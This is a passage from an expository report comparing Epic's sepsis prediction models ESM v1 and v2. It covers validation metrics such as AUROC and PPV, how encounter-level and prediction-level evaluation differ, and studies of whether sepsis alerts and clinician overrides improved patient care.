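Epic trained ESM v1 on billing codes, using data from only three organizations, and the model took clinicians' own orders as inputs. When Epic rebuilt the model, it addressed all three weaknesses and also replaced the algorithm. Testing both versions on the same patients can therefore show whether the changes helped as a group, but not how much each contributed.

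### What Epic changed

Epic began developing ESM v2 in February 2021 and released it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Development thus began four months before the Michigan test of ESM v1 was published.

| | ESM v1 | ESM v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Penalized logistic regression | Gradient-boosted decision trees |
| Training label | Diagnosis code for sepsis | Sepsis-3 |
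| Antibiotics | Orders for common types are inputs | Less reliance on orders |
| Training patients | Three health care organizations | Three health systems, with the option of retraining on a hospital's own patients |

In ESM v1's regression, a fast pulse adds the same amount to every patient's weighted sum, but the rebuilt model's decision trees can treat it differently depending on the patient's temperature or white cell count. Epic started with 900 candidate variables and ended with 66 features, according to Tuttle and colleagues. The trees can also work with missing values, which helps early in a visit, when few results are back. But this means a missing lactate result can affect the score, so the score can depend on whether a clinician ordered the test.

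Epic told Becker's that Sepsis-3 didn't exist when the company developed its first model, and that doctors from leading health care organizations had helped it choose the sepsis definition for the second. The training data for the first model, ESM v1, ended in 2015, a year before Sepsis-3 was published.

Internal documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic was reducing the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, but the rebuilt model, ESM v2, still uses some information about treatment. Dutta and colleagues list the drugs that staff have given among its inputs. If those include antibiotics, the score can still rise because a doctor has started treatment, though only after a nurse has given the first dose.

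The same documents show that Epic advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. At Mass General Brigham, Epic set the model type, inputs and training settings. The health system's staff matched each input to their records and trained the model on their patients. Patrick Lyons, who led the study of ESM v1 at nine hospitals, told STAT (2022) that local training was likely to make the model more accurate at many hospitals, even those with very different patients.

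### Both versions on the same patients

Wong and colleagues, including Lyons, tested that prediction. They collected 227,091 encounters at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. Collection at each system started just after it switched to ESM v2. The new version sent the alerts while the old one kept calculating scores that nobody saw, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients, using the same Sepsis-3 label.

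ESM v2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for ESM v1, and it did better at all four systems and at every threshold. At thresholds that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, the PPV was 13 to 26 percent for ESM v2 and 7 to 14 percent for ESM v1. Clinicians would have had to assess about four to eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis using ESM v2, and seven to 14 using ESM v1.

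The table shows ESM v2's results at each system. Specificity, PPV and lead time are for the threshold that catches 60 percent of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinical recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
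| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before clinical recognition | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

A hospital can't copy another hospital's threshold. A patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three systems. At a threshold of 25, Epic's suggested starting point, Michigan would catch fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases, and the others would catch more than 60 percent but with more false alarms.

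Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops during a hospital stay. It did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department. Visits without sepsis were also shorter there, with a median of about five hours at both, compared with 17 hours at Michigan and 24 in Oregon. Telling a septic patient from someone who goes home after five hours is usually easy, so MetroHealth's 0.92 is partly due to its mix of patients. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two versions, since both scored the same people.

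The most important improvement is in predictions made before clinicians recognized sepsis. When only these predictions were counted, the AUROC of ESM v2 fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, while that of ESM v1 fell more. At the University of Michigan, ESM v2 scored 0.80, compared with 0.47 for ESM v1 in a similar test by Kamran and colleagues. The two studies used different labels and years, so the new model may not account for the whole difference.

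The lead times are less impressive, and they cover only the 60 percent of septic patients whom the model flagged. At Emory, half of those alerts came less than 1.4 hours before a clinician's first order. In Oregon, the lead time was close to zero for a quarter of the flagged patients. An hour's warning can still matter to a patient in shock if somebody acts on it.

### Advantages the new version had

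The comparison favored ESM v2 in several ways. The researchers tested both versions against Sepsis-3, but Epic had trained only ESM v2 to predict it. Each health system had also tuned ESM v2 on data from its own past patients. Clinicians saw only ESM v2's alerts, so if their responses led to extra sepsis labels, those labels would have made ESM v2 look more accurate, but not necessarily ESM v1.

The new version also did well in silent tests, where nobody could see its scores, so live alerts can't explain most of its accuracy. Its encounter-level AUROC was 0.89 in the test by Dutta and colleagues and 0.86 in the one by Tuttle and colleagues.

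In *External validation of a widely available, localizable sepsis early detection model*, Currey and Tarabichi (2025) also compared the two versions using Sepsis-3, across 35,076 emergency department visits at a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who can't pay. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUROC was 0.90 for ESM v2 and 0.77 for ESM v1. This agrees with the larger study but isn't fully independent of it, because Currey and Tarabichi worked on both.

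### Septic patients without a usable score

The four-system results leave out many patients who became septic soon after they arrived. Wong and colleagues tested both versions without patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour but had no complete blood count by then, because first-hour scores are unreliable without that test. These patients made up 30 percent of septic patients at Michigan, 20 percent at MetroHealth, 15 percent in Oregon and 10 percent at Emory. Those percentages imply that the researchers excluded about 1,700 septic patients and kept 7,401.

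If the excluded patients count as missed, the model's sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60 to 42 percent:

60% × (1 − 0.301) ≈ 42%

At Emory it falls only to 54 percent. The figure depends partly on how quickly a hospital draws blood and runs the test, so a faster laboratory could make the model useful to more patients.

It would be harsh to count all of these patients as failures of the model. The label requires a culture and antibiotics, so clinicians had probably begun testing or treating many of them within the hour, and an alert would have added little. But a hospital that expects the model to screen patients on arrival should know that the model may have no reliable score for many of the sickest.

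### One result per visit or one per score

ESM v2 calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so researchers must decide whether to evaluate each hospital visit or each score. In an encounter-level test, they record one result per visit, usually based on the patient's highest score before sepsis or, if there was no sepsis, the highest score of the visit. In a prediction-level test, they judge each score by whether sepsis began within a set time afterward, called the horizon.

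Suppose a hospital scores two patients, A and B, every six hours for two days and sends an alert when a score is 25 or higher. Only Patient A develops sepsis, at 8 p.m. on the second day.

| | Day 1, midnight | 6 a.m. | Noon | 6 p.m. | Day 2, midnight | 6 a.m. | Noon | 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 30 | 28 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Patient B | 22 | 18 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 16 | 12 | 10 |

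At the encounter level, the model makes no errors. Patient A's highest score is 30, above the threshold, and Patient B's is 22, below it. Sensitivity, specificity and PPV are all 100 percent, and the AUROC is 1.

At the prediction level with a 12-hour horizon, only Patient A's last two scores (15 and 27) count as cases, because sepsis followed within 12 hours. The model flagged one of the two, so its sensitivity is 50 percent. Of its three alerts, at scores of 30, 28 and 27, only the one at 27 was correct, so its PPV is 33 percent. The AUROC compares each of the two case scores with each of the other 14 scores. The case score is higher in 21 of the 28 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

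The two alerts on the first morning account for most of the difference. They came more than a day and a half before Patient A became septic, when there may have been nothing to find. They were useful if an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, and the encounter-level result is then the better guide. But if a nurse has to check the patient for sepsis right away after each alert, these two wasted her time, and the prediction-level result is closer to what she experienced.

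### How the same scores produced three AUROCs

Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to ESM v2 at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. They used 31,951 hospital visits from August through October 2024, of which 1,049 (3.3 percent) involved sepsis. The hospitals ran the general version of the model, without training it on their own patients, and clinicians didn't see the scores.

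For the encounter-level test, the researchers took each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis and every other patient's highest score from the whole visit. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62 percent and the median lead time was two hours.

For the prediction-level test, the researchers started two hours after admission and moved forward an hour at a time. At each hour, they took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They averaged the hourly results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and the PPV fell from 14.5 percent to 4 percent, which means about 24 false alerts for every true one.

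The researchers then simulated muting, in which the software waits a set time after each alert before sending another about the same patient. A patient whose score stayed above the threshold for a full day would trigger 96 alerts without muting, but only three with eight-hour muting. With eight-hour muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alerts suppress later alerts that would have been correct. If a patient triggers an alert at 9 a.m. and becomes septic at 6 p.m., the alert counts as false because it came nine hours ahead, outside the eight-hour horizon. It also suppresses further alerts until 5 p.m., which leaves only an hour for a correct one.

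This is a risk when staff dismiss an alert and stop worrying, but 0.53 probably makes muting look worse than it is. A nurse who examined the patient at 9 a.m. may have kept a closer watch all day, which the calculation doesn't count. The figure measures how well the alerts matched an eight-hour window. Muting did not change the model's ability to rank patients.

### Why the highest score flatters a model

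The encounter-level method takes a septic patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis begins, which requires knowing when it will begin. A nurse looking at a score of 30 doesn't know when, or whether, the patient will develop sepsis. The method also discards any false alarms the septic patient triggered before those eight hours.

Tuttle and colleagues add that patients without sepsis tend to have short stays, which gives them fewer chances to reach a high score. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, enough for about 19 scores, while a full eight-hour window contains 32. If the scores were independent random numbers, the septic patient would have the higher maximum 63 percent of the time:

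32 / (32 + 19) ≈ 0.63

Differences in length of stay can also lower a model's result. A quarter of the patients without sepsis stayed more than 30 hours, long enough for at least 120 scores. If scores were random, a septic patient's highest score would exceed that of one of these patients only about 21 percent of the time.

The mix of patients probably matters more. In the encounter-level test, the model gets credit for ranking a septic patient above someone who went home after four hours with a minor problem. The hourly test compares only patients at the same point in their hospital stays, and most people with minor problems leave within the first few hours. The hourly test also excludes sepsis that began in the first two hours.

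The averaging makes the task even harder. At Tufts, 72 percent of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, but the average weights each hour by the number of patients present, not the number who became septic. The model's performance on the second and third days therefore counts heavily, although few cases began then.

The model also performed worse for older patients, even at the encounter level. Patients over 69 accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases at Tufts. In this age group, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.86 overall, and the model flagged about a third of the patients who never developed sepsis.

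### Higher prediction-level results at four other systems

Wong and colleagues also ran prediction-level tests and got much better AUROCs.

| | Tuttle and colleagues | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of ESM v2 | General | Tuned at each system |
| Encounter-level AUROC | 0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Prediction-level AUROC | 0.62 (8-hour horizon) | 0.75–0.86 (4-hour horizon), 0.75–0.85 (12-hour horizon) |
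| Prediction-level PPV | 4% | 2–4% (4-hour horizon), 3–5% (12-hour horizon) |

Local training may explain some of the difference in prediction-level AUROC, and Tuttle and colleagues expect it would have improved their results. But it is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because the general version did about as well at the encounter level as the tuned versions did elsewhere.

The hourly method is a more likely reason. Pooling all the scores instead adds many easy comparisons, such as between a septic patient in the emergency department and someone recovering on the tenth day. Running both calculations on one tuned model would show how much the method matters.

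The two studies agree much better on PPV, which determines how much work the alerts create. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a 12-hour horizon, staff would have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient about to become septic. With a four-hour horizon, the number rises to between 24 and 69. If sepsis at any later point in the stay counts, it falls to between four and eight, which would be reasonable for a watch list. In their simulation, muting alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

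A prediction-level PPV of 4 percent means that sepsis followed 4 percent of alerts within the prediction horizon. The share of flagged patients who developed sepsis can be higher, because one patient whose score stays high can produce dozens of false alerts, and an alert 13 hours before sepsis counts as false if the horizon is 12 hours. But nurses receive alerts one at a time, and a nurse who has answered 20 without finding sepsis has an understandable reason to override the next.

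### Which explanations the rebuild supports

ESM v2 ranked patients almost as well before clinicians' first orders as it did before sepsis began, so it can't depend mainly on those orders. That fits the view that label leakage had harmed ESM v1. But using fewer antibiotic orders can't be the only reason ESM v2 improved, since the simple model that Kamran and colleagues built without any orders barely beat chance before treatment. ESM v2 may also still depend somewhat on clinicians' suspicion, since its AUROC in Boston fell to 0.75 before the first lactate order.

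The new label may explain why outside testing supported Epic's own figures for ESM v2. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at its three test sites, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92. Outside tests of ESM v1 had produced AUROCs well below Epic's, but most of them used a different label from Epic's, whereas the ESM v2 evaluations all used Sepsis-3.

Dutta and colleagues suggest instead that local training protects a model from the usual drop in accuracy at a new hospital. The Tufts result counts against this as the main explanation, because the general version reached 0.86 there without local training. Still, Tufts is a single health system, and its patients may resemble those whose data Epic used.

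Local training may also have made results more consistent between hospitals. Across the four systems, AUROC varied by 0.19 for ESM v1 and 0.10 for ESM v2, although a more accurate model has less room to vary. The remaining differences show that tuning didn't make the model equally good everywhere. Tuning can't make septic patients as easy to distinguish from other patients at a referral center as they are in a busy emergency department.

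No published result isolates the effect of the decision trees. To separate the four changes properly, researchers would have to build a model for every combination of old and new:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 models

They would then test all 16 on the same patients. Epic could do this with the data it already has, but outside researchers would need access to the training process. A hospital could do a smaller version by running the general and locally trained models silently side by side. Wong and colleagues couldn't make even that comparison, because all four systems had tuned the model before turning it on.

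Judging by the rebuild, hospital records contain enough information to rank patients by sepsis risk before clinicians place their first orders, so a lack of information doesn't explain ESM v1's failure. This doesn't show that ESM v2 predicts sepsis better than clinicians do, because nobody asked the doctors and nurses at these hospitals which patients they suspected of having sepsis before they ordered anything. The sepsis label also includes only patients whom clinicians eventually treated.

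### Which version a hospital uses

Many hospitals were slow to switch. In May 2025, Epic reported that 125 health care organizations were using ESM v1 and 78 were using ESM v2, according to Dutta and colleagues. By August 2025, 95 were using ESM v2, but Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 were still using ESM v1. Local training may be one obstacle because it requires staff who can match dozens of inputs to the hospital's own records and check the result.

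Epic has objected when people cited tests of the old model as evidence about its current product. In 2023, after the North Carolina study appeared, the company told Becker's Hospital Review that the findings did not reflect the updated version. It said hospitals using that version had seen timelier alerts and fewer false positives, but Becker's gave no figures. In 2026, Epic made a similar point to TechTarget about the pooled AUROC of 0.65.

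Epic is right that the record of ESM v1 cannot be used against ESM v2. That record includes the AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, the 0.47 before treatment and the late alerts in North Carolina. A hospital still running ESM v1 also cannot defend it with results from ESM v2. Before deciding how much weight to give an alert, clinicians should find out which version produced it and whether their hospital has tuned and tested that version on its own patients.

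## Whether alerts improved care despite weak accuracy

Hospitals buy alerts to get patients treated sooner, and accuracy tests don't measure whether that happens. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM v1) ranked patients poorly by sepsis risk in Michigan, but in a randomized study at one emergency department, patients received antibiotics sooner when staff could see its alerts.

### How a less accurate score can help

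A score that is less accurate than a doctor may still be useful because it checks every patient all night, while the doctor may see each one for ten minutes in the morning. It may also catch different cases. Suppose clinicians recognize a share c of septic patients in time, and the score flags a share m of those they miss. The share that either one catches is then:

c + (1 − c) × m

The score's overall sensitivity doesn't appear in this formula. A score that flags few septic patients can help a lot if clinicians have overlooked those patients, and one that flags many adds nothing if clinicians are already treating them all. In the 2021 Michigan test, clinicians gave timely antibiotics to about 66 percent of septic patients, and ESM v1 flagged about 21 percent of the rest:

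0.66 + 0.34 × 0.21 ≈ 0.73

At best, then, the alerts could have raised the share treated on time from 66 to 73 percent. To achieve this, staff would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations. If each response took five minutes, the total would be about 580 hours, or roughly three hours for each of the 183 patients who might have been treated sooner. Many hospitals would accept that, but the estimate assumes one alert per patient and that staff don't become less careful as alerts accumulate.

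Staff may not keep reading alerts so carefully. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* finds that many doctors in training consider sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital where an early screening process raised so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged from it. To limit false alarms in the next version, the hospital chose a threshold with a sensitivity of 76 percent instead of the 80 percent it had wanted.

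Pressure to act quickly can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics. In *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, a talk to Ohio hospitals, Tarabichi (2021) recalled that a proposal to judge hospitals on how fast they gave antibiotics for pneumonia had led to reports of misdiagnosis and overuse.

### A randomized study of ESM v1

Yasir Tarabichi, an intensive care physician, led the randomized study at MetroHealth's main emergency department in Cleveland between August and December 2019. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 598 patients whose scores triggered an alert. The last digit of each patient's internal ID number determined whether staff saw the alert. For 285 patients, a flag appeared in the health record and the software notified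 an emergency department pharmacist. For the other 313, the software recorded the alert without showing it to anyone.

The P value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alert had no effect.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of the hospital, out of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
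| Died in the hospital | 4.6% | 8.0% | 0.086 |
| Died within 28 days | 6.0% | 9.9% | 0.077 |
| Median time from alert to antibiotic order | 0.6 hours | 1.4 hours | 0.043 |
| Median time from order to first dose | 0.4 hours | 0.7 hours | 0.001 |

The study gives good evidence that the alert and the pharmacist together sped up treatment. The evidence on survival is weaker, with 13 hospital deaths in one group and 25 in the other. The difference is also larger than faster antibiotics would probably produce. In the New York data, each hour of delay was associated with 4 percent higher odds of death, so giving antibiotics 42 minutes sooner would lower the odds by about 3 percent, but in Cleveland the odds were 45 percent lower. Either other parts of the patients' care improved too, or chance exaggerated the benefit.

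Much of the benefit came from the pharmacists. According to PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis in the Emergency Department*, a pharmacist who received an alert reviewed the chart and conferred with the patient's doctor or other provider. If they suspected sepsis, the pharmacist sped up the blood tests, antibiotics and fluids. The last row of the table shows their effect most clearly, because a pharmacist can speed up the delivery of an antibiotic that a doctor has already ordered, which a better prediction can't do. A hospital without a risk score might get part of the benefit by having pharmacists speed up every urgent antibiotic order.

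The alerts didn't lead to more treatment. Around 70 percent of patients in both groups received antibiotics, and Tarabichi reported no difference in diagnoses of C. difficile, an intestinal infection that antibiotics can trigger. But a study of this size could easily miss an uncommon harm.

The staff knew which patients had alerts, and knowing this could have influenced the patients' care in other ways. All of the staff had received sepsis training before the study began, but they treated both groups, so the training can't explain the difference between the groups. Boussina and colleagues point out that the study covered a single center and its results had not been generalized.

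Tarabichi told Case Western Reserve University that tests like the Michigan one evaluated the score "in isolation," when it is meant to support a team. He is right that the two kinds of study measure different things. But the Michigan researchers partly accounted for clinicians by counting how many flagged patients had already received timely antibiotics.

The model also had an easier task in Cleveland. Before the study, the hospital ran it silently for nine months and measured how well it predicted death or at least three days in intensive care among emergency patients with suspected infection. Its sensitivity was 89.5 percent and its PPV was 27 percent. Because infection was already suspected in these patients, the figures don't show that the model could find infections nobody had noticed. About 54 percent of the silent alerts came before the patient's first antibiotic, so an alert could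 still have sped up treatment in many cases.

### Automatic calls to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey used the Epic Deterioration Index, which had ranked ward patients less well than the paper score NEWS in the Yale New Haven comparison. The index recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. When a score reached about 60, the software notified the hospital's rapid response team on their mobile devices, without waiting for a ward nurse or doctor to read an alert (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

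The study, published in the journal NEJM AI, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that 23.1 percent of such patients died in the hospital before the change and 18.6 percent afterward. The share of stays with a call to the rapid response team rose from 25.3 to 37.5 percent, while transfers to intensive care didn't rise significantly.

The reported 18 percent reduction refers to the odds of death after adjustment for differences in patients' risk. Without adjustment, the odds fell by 24 percent:

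(0.186 / 0.814) ÷ (0.231 / 0.769) ≈ 0.76

The adjustment therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent benefit, which suggests that the later patients were at somewhat lower risk to begin with. An 18 percent reduction in the odds of death would lower the risk from the original 23.1 percent to about 19.8 percent, a relative fall of 14 percent.

Even the adjusted benefit looks large for the number of extra visits. For every 100 high-risk patients, about 12 more received a visit from the team and about three fewer died. If the extra visits were the only cause, roughly one in four of them would have prevented a death. Some of the benefit could have come from earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway, but other changes probably contributed too.

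The health system trained its staff, added alerts to the record and monitored how the tool was working. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that the index's introduction overlapped with the final stages of a move to Epic's record software, which was due to finish that October. If nurses recorded vital signs or assessments differently in the new software, different patients might have reached a score of 60. Deaths among high-risk patients could then have fallen partly because the group included healthier people.

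RWJBarnabas Health attributes the result to the program as a whole. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, credits "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm. Pennic overstates the evidence in writing that the steady rate of transfers proves early visits prevent unnecessary intensive care. The rate could also have stayed steady because many of the added visits went to patients who were never going to need intensive care.

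A study of the same index at Stanford had a stronger design. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above an alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be much alike, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is likely to come from the alert and the response to it. The study included 9,938 patients on four general medical units. The alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

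Stanford counted a reduction in rapid response calls as part of its success, while the RWJBarnabas program was supposed to work by increasing them. Stanford's alerts prompted nurses and physicians to discuss the patient together, which may have made some calls unnecessary. The two hospitals used the same index but asked staff to respond to it differently, so neither result shows what effect the score would have with another response. The Stanford estimate also applies only to patients near the threshold.

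### Trials of a three-item score and of nurses' records

The best evidence that a weak score can help comes from a trial of qSOFA at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, summarized in Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024). The researchers divided 45 wards into nine groups and turned on the alert in one group after another, in random order, every two months, so they could compare wards with and without alerts during the same months. A before-and-after study can't do this.

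Patients on wards with the alert were significantly less likely to die in the hospital within 90 days. This result doesn't contradict the international sepsis guideline, which favors SIRS and MEWS over qSOFA, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial compared qSOFA with no screening. A more sensitive score might have done better, or it might have raised so many false alarms that nurses stopped responding.

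The trial also found signs of harm. C. difficile infections, kidney replacement therapy such as dialysis, and emergency calls for cardiac arrest all became more common with screening. The extra emergency calls may not mean more patients had cardiac arrests, but the infections are a plausible result of giving more antibiotics.

Another randomized trial, in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, tested software that analyzed nurses' records in real time to produce warnings. NEJM Clinician reports that 0.55 percent of patients died in units with the warnings, compared with 0.95 percent in the others, or about one fewer death for every 250 patients. Because the model relies on signs of nurses' concern, it could help by getting that concern to a doctor sooner, but it may be a poor test of whether software can outperform nurses.

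### Earlier results from San Diego and Johns Hopkins

COMPOSER, which sent alerts to nurses at two San Diego emergency departments, was an early example of a sepsis model linked to fewer deaths. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the alerts began with 1,152 from the 145 days after. They estimated that 11.4 percent of the later patients would have died without the alerts. In fact 9.5 percent died, which is about 22 fewer deaths than estimated.

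More than half of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical forecast that the death rate would have risen without the alerts. The observed death rate among septic patients fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3 percent before the alerts to 9.5 percent after. The improvement was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

A change in who was labeled septic could explain the fall in the death rate. The departments recorded about 7.2 septic patients a day before the alerts and 7.9 a day afterward, or roughly 110 more than expected over the 145 days. If those 110 were milder cases who all survived and were counted only because an alert had led to cultures and antibiotics, the death rate without them would have been about 10.5 percent, almost the same as before. But the later period was mostly winter, so infections may have been more common, and the patients' lactate levels and organ dysfunction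 scores hadn't changed. Still, a study that counts deaths only among labeled patients can't rule out a change in labeling. Boussina and colleagues also didn't examine how the alerts affected patients without sepsis.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, in which septic patients were 18 percent less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts. But the patients whose alerts clinicians acted on may have had clearer symptoms than the rest, or been in departments with more staff to treat them.

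In May 2026 the FDA cleared TREWS, which Bayesian Health now sells. Clearance means the agency considers a product substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. That is a lower standard than showing in a randomized trial that patients do better.

### A 2026 study of Epic's sepsis model

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports much larger benefits for Epic's sepsis model. The researchers compared 86,884 hospital encounters from before clinicians could see the scores with 14,254 from the four months after the model went live in August 2024. They used models trained on the earlier encounters to estimate what would have happened without the alerts.

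| | Expected without the alerts | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Died in the hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Long hospital stay | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Received antibiotics | 47.04% | 43.52% |

It is hard to believe that the alerts caused the whole drop in antibiotic use and deaths. Deaths from all causes combined were a third lower than expected, so unless every patient who died had sepsis, the alerts would have had to prevent well over a third of sepsis deaths within four months.

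The number of encounters also suggests that the two periods weren't comparable, since there were about 195 a day in the earlier period and about 111 in the later one. If the later data left out patients who were still in the hospital in late December, for example, they would have missed some of the longest and most serious stays. Deaths, long stays and antibiotic use would then have looked lower even if the model had no effect.

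### How often clinicians were right to dismiss an alert

Clinicians don't always dismiss an alert because they disagree with it. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they sometimes bypassed Epic's sepsis alert because it conflicted with their own assessment. In other cases they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis, were busy with an urgent task, or weren't on the team responsible for the patient.

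A clinician overrides an alert only when their own assessment conflicts with it. Someone who closes an alert because sepsis treatment has already begun agrees with the score. A doctor who closes one during a resuscitation has ignored it, and may turn out to be right only because most alerts are false. If the software records all three cases as dismissals, the hospital can't use the dismissal rate to judge the clinicians or the model.

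The San Diego nurses' replies were more informative because they distinguished disagreement with an alert from treatment already under way. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the COMPOSER study, describes only 5.9 percent of the alerts as dismissed, but that figure counts alerts nurses closed without replying and excludes those they overrode. Nurses may have been willing to reply partly because each received fewer than two alerts a month.

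Johns Hopkins kept the most useful record of overrides. When its sepsis alert, TREWS, flagged a patient, clinicians could record in the alert whether they thought the patient had sepsis. Between 2018 and 2020, they did so for 28,243 patients, or 89 percent of those with an alert. The table compares their answers with a later classification of the records. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

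| Clinician's answer | Later classified as septic | Not classified as septic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| No sepsis | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |

Clinicians dismissed 62 percent of the alerts they answered, and about 87 percent of those dismissals agreed with the later classification. Random dismissals would have agreed about 73 percent of the time, so the clinicians' judgment added information. The PPV was 27 percent for all the alerts they answered and 51 percent for those they confirmed. But they also dismissed correct alerts for about 29 percent of the septic patients in this group.

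The 87 percent may be too high, because this classification, like most sepsis labels, could miss patients whose doctors wrongly dismissed the alert and never ordered tests. It could also be too low, if some patients developed sepsis only after a clinician had correctly said they didn't have it.

Some dismissals probably had more to do with workload than with the patient. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for septic patients between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m., even after the researchers accounted for differences in symptoms. They were also less likely to answer an alert promptly if their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours. Other dismissals look more like honest mistakes, since clinicians dismissed alerts more often when septic patients lacked the usual symptoms.

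Repetition can also make dismissing alerts a habit. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* studies this using 66,049 alerts about urinary catheters at two Singapore hospitals. The same warning appeared every time a physician opened an affected patient's record. A physician who has closed the alert 20 times may close the next one before reading which patient it concerns.

### What better outcomes reveal about accuracy

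A trial of an alert compares patients whose clinicians receive the alert with patients whose clinicians don't. The result shows whether clinicians do better with the alert. It can't show whether the clinicians or the model were more accurate, because no group relies on the model alone and trials usually don't record what clinicians thought before the alert appeared.

An alert can improve care even if its score is inaccurate. If an alert picked patients at random and sent a pharmacist to each one, some of those patients would have sepsis, and a few might get antibiotics sooner. An accurate score can also fail to help. In the Maastricht trial, physicians almost never changed their plans after seeing the score. The effect on patients depends on whether the alert reaches someone who didn't already know the patient was at risk, and on what that person does next.

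Researchers could study both accuracy and outcomes in one trial by asking clinicians to estimate each patient's risk before randomly showing or hiding the alert. They could then compare the clinicians' estimates with the model's among patients whose alerts stayed hidden, because no response to an alert would have affected those patients' outcomes. A third group could receive the same pharmacist visit or team call, but triggered by a simple rule such as SIRS, to show how much of any benefit came from the score. In Cleveland, this would have shown whether using ESM v1 to select patients for pharmacist visits worked better than using the four routine measurements in SIRS.

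## Settings where expert overrides stopped helping, and how they differ

When clinicians at Johns Hopkins dismissed a sepsis alert, they were right about 87 percent of the time, according to a later classification of the records. Experts in some other fields do much worse when they overrule a model. In one large American city, nine out of ten judges made less accurate bail decisions by overruling a risk score than they would have by following it. Hospitals can learn from such cases when to trust an override, provided the cases resemble a hospital ward in relevant ways.

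### When an override improves a decision

An override changes a decision only when the clinician and the model disagree, so overrides improve accuracy only if the clinician is right more often than the model in those cases. Suppose a doctor and a model each judge whether 1,000 patients have sepsis, and they disagree on 100 of them. The model is right in 60 of those cases and the doctor in 40. If the doctor overruled the model every time they disagreed, she would make 20 more errors than if she always followed it.

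A clinician who is less accurate than a model overall can still improve on its predictions if she overrules it only when she feels sure. Suppose she overrules it for 30 of 100 patients and is right about 20 of them. She corrects 20 of the model's errors and adds 10 of her own, for a net gain of 10 correct predictions. Average accuracy doesn't show this gain, because it depends on which disagreements she acts on.

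*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses predicted whether patients would need a hospital bed. The nurses were right 69 percent of the time, less often than a scoring tool, but they did better than the tool when they were more confident that a patient would need a bed.

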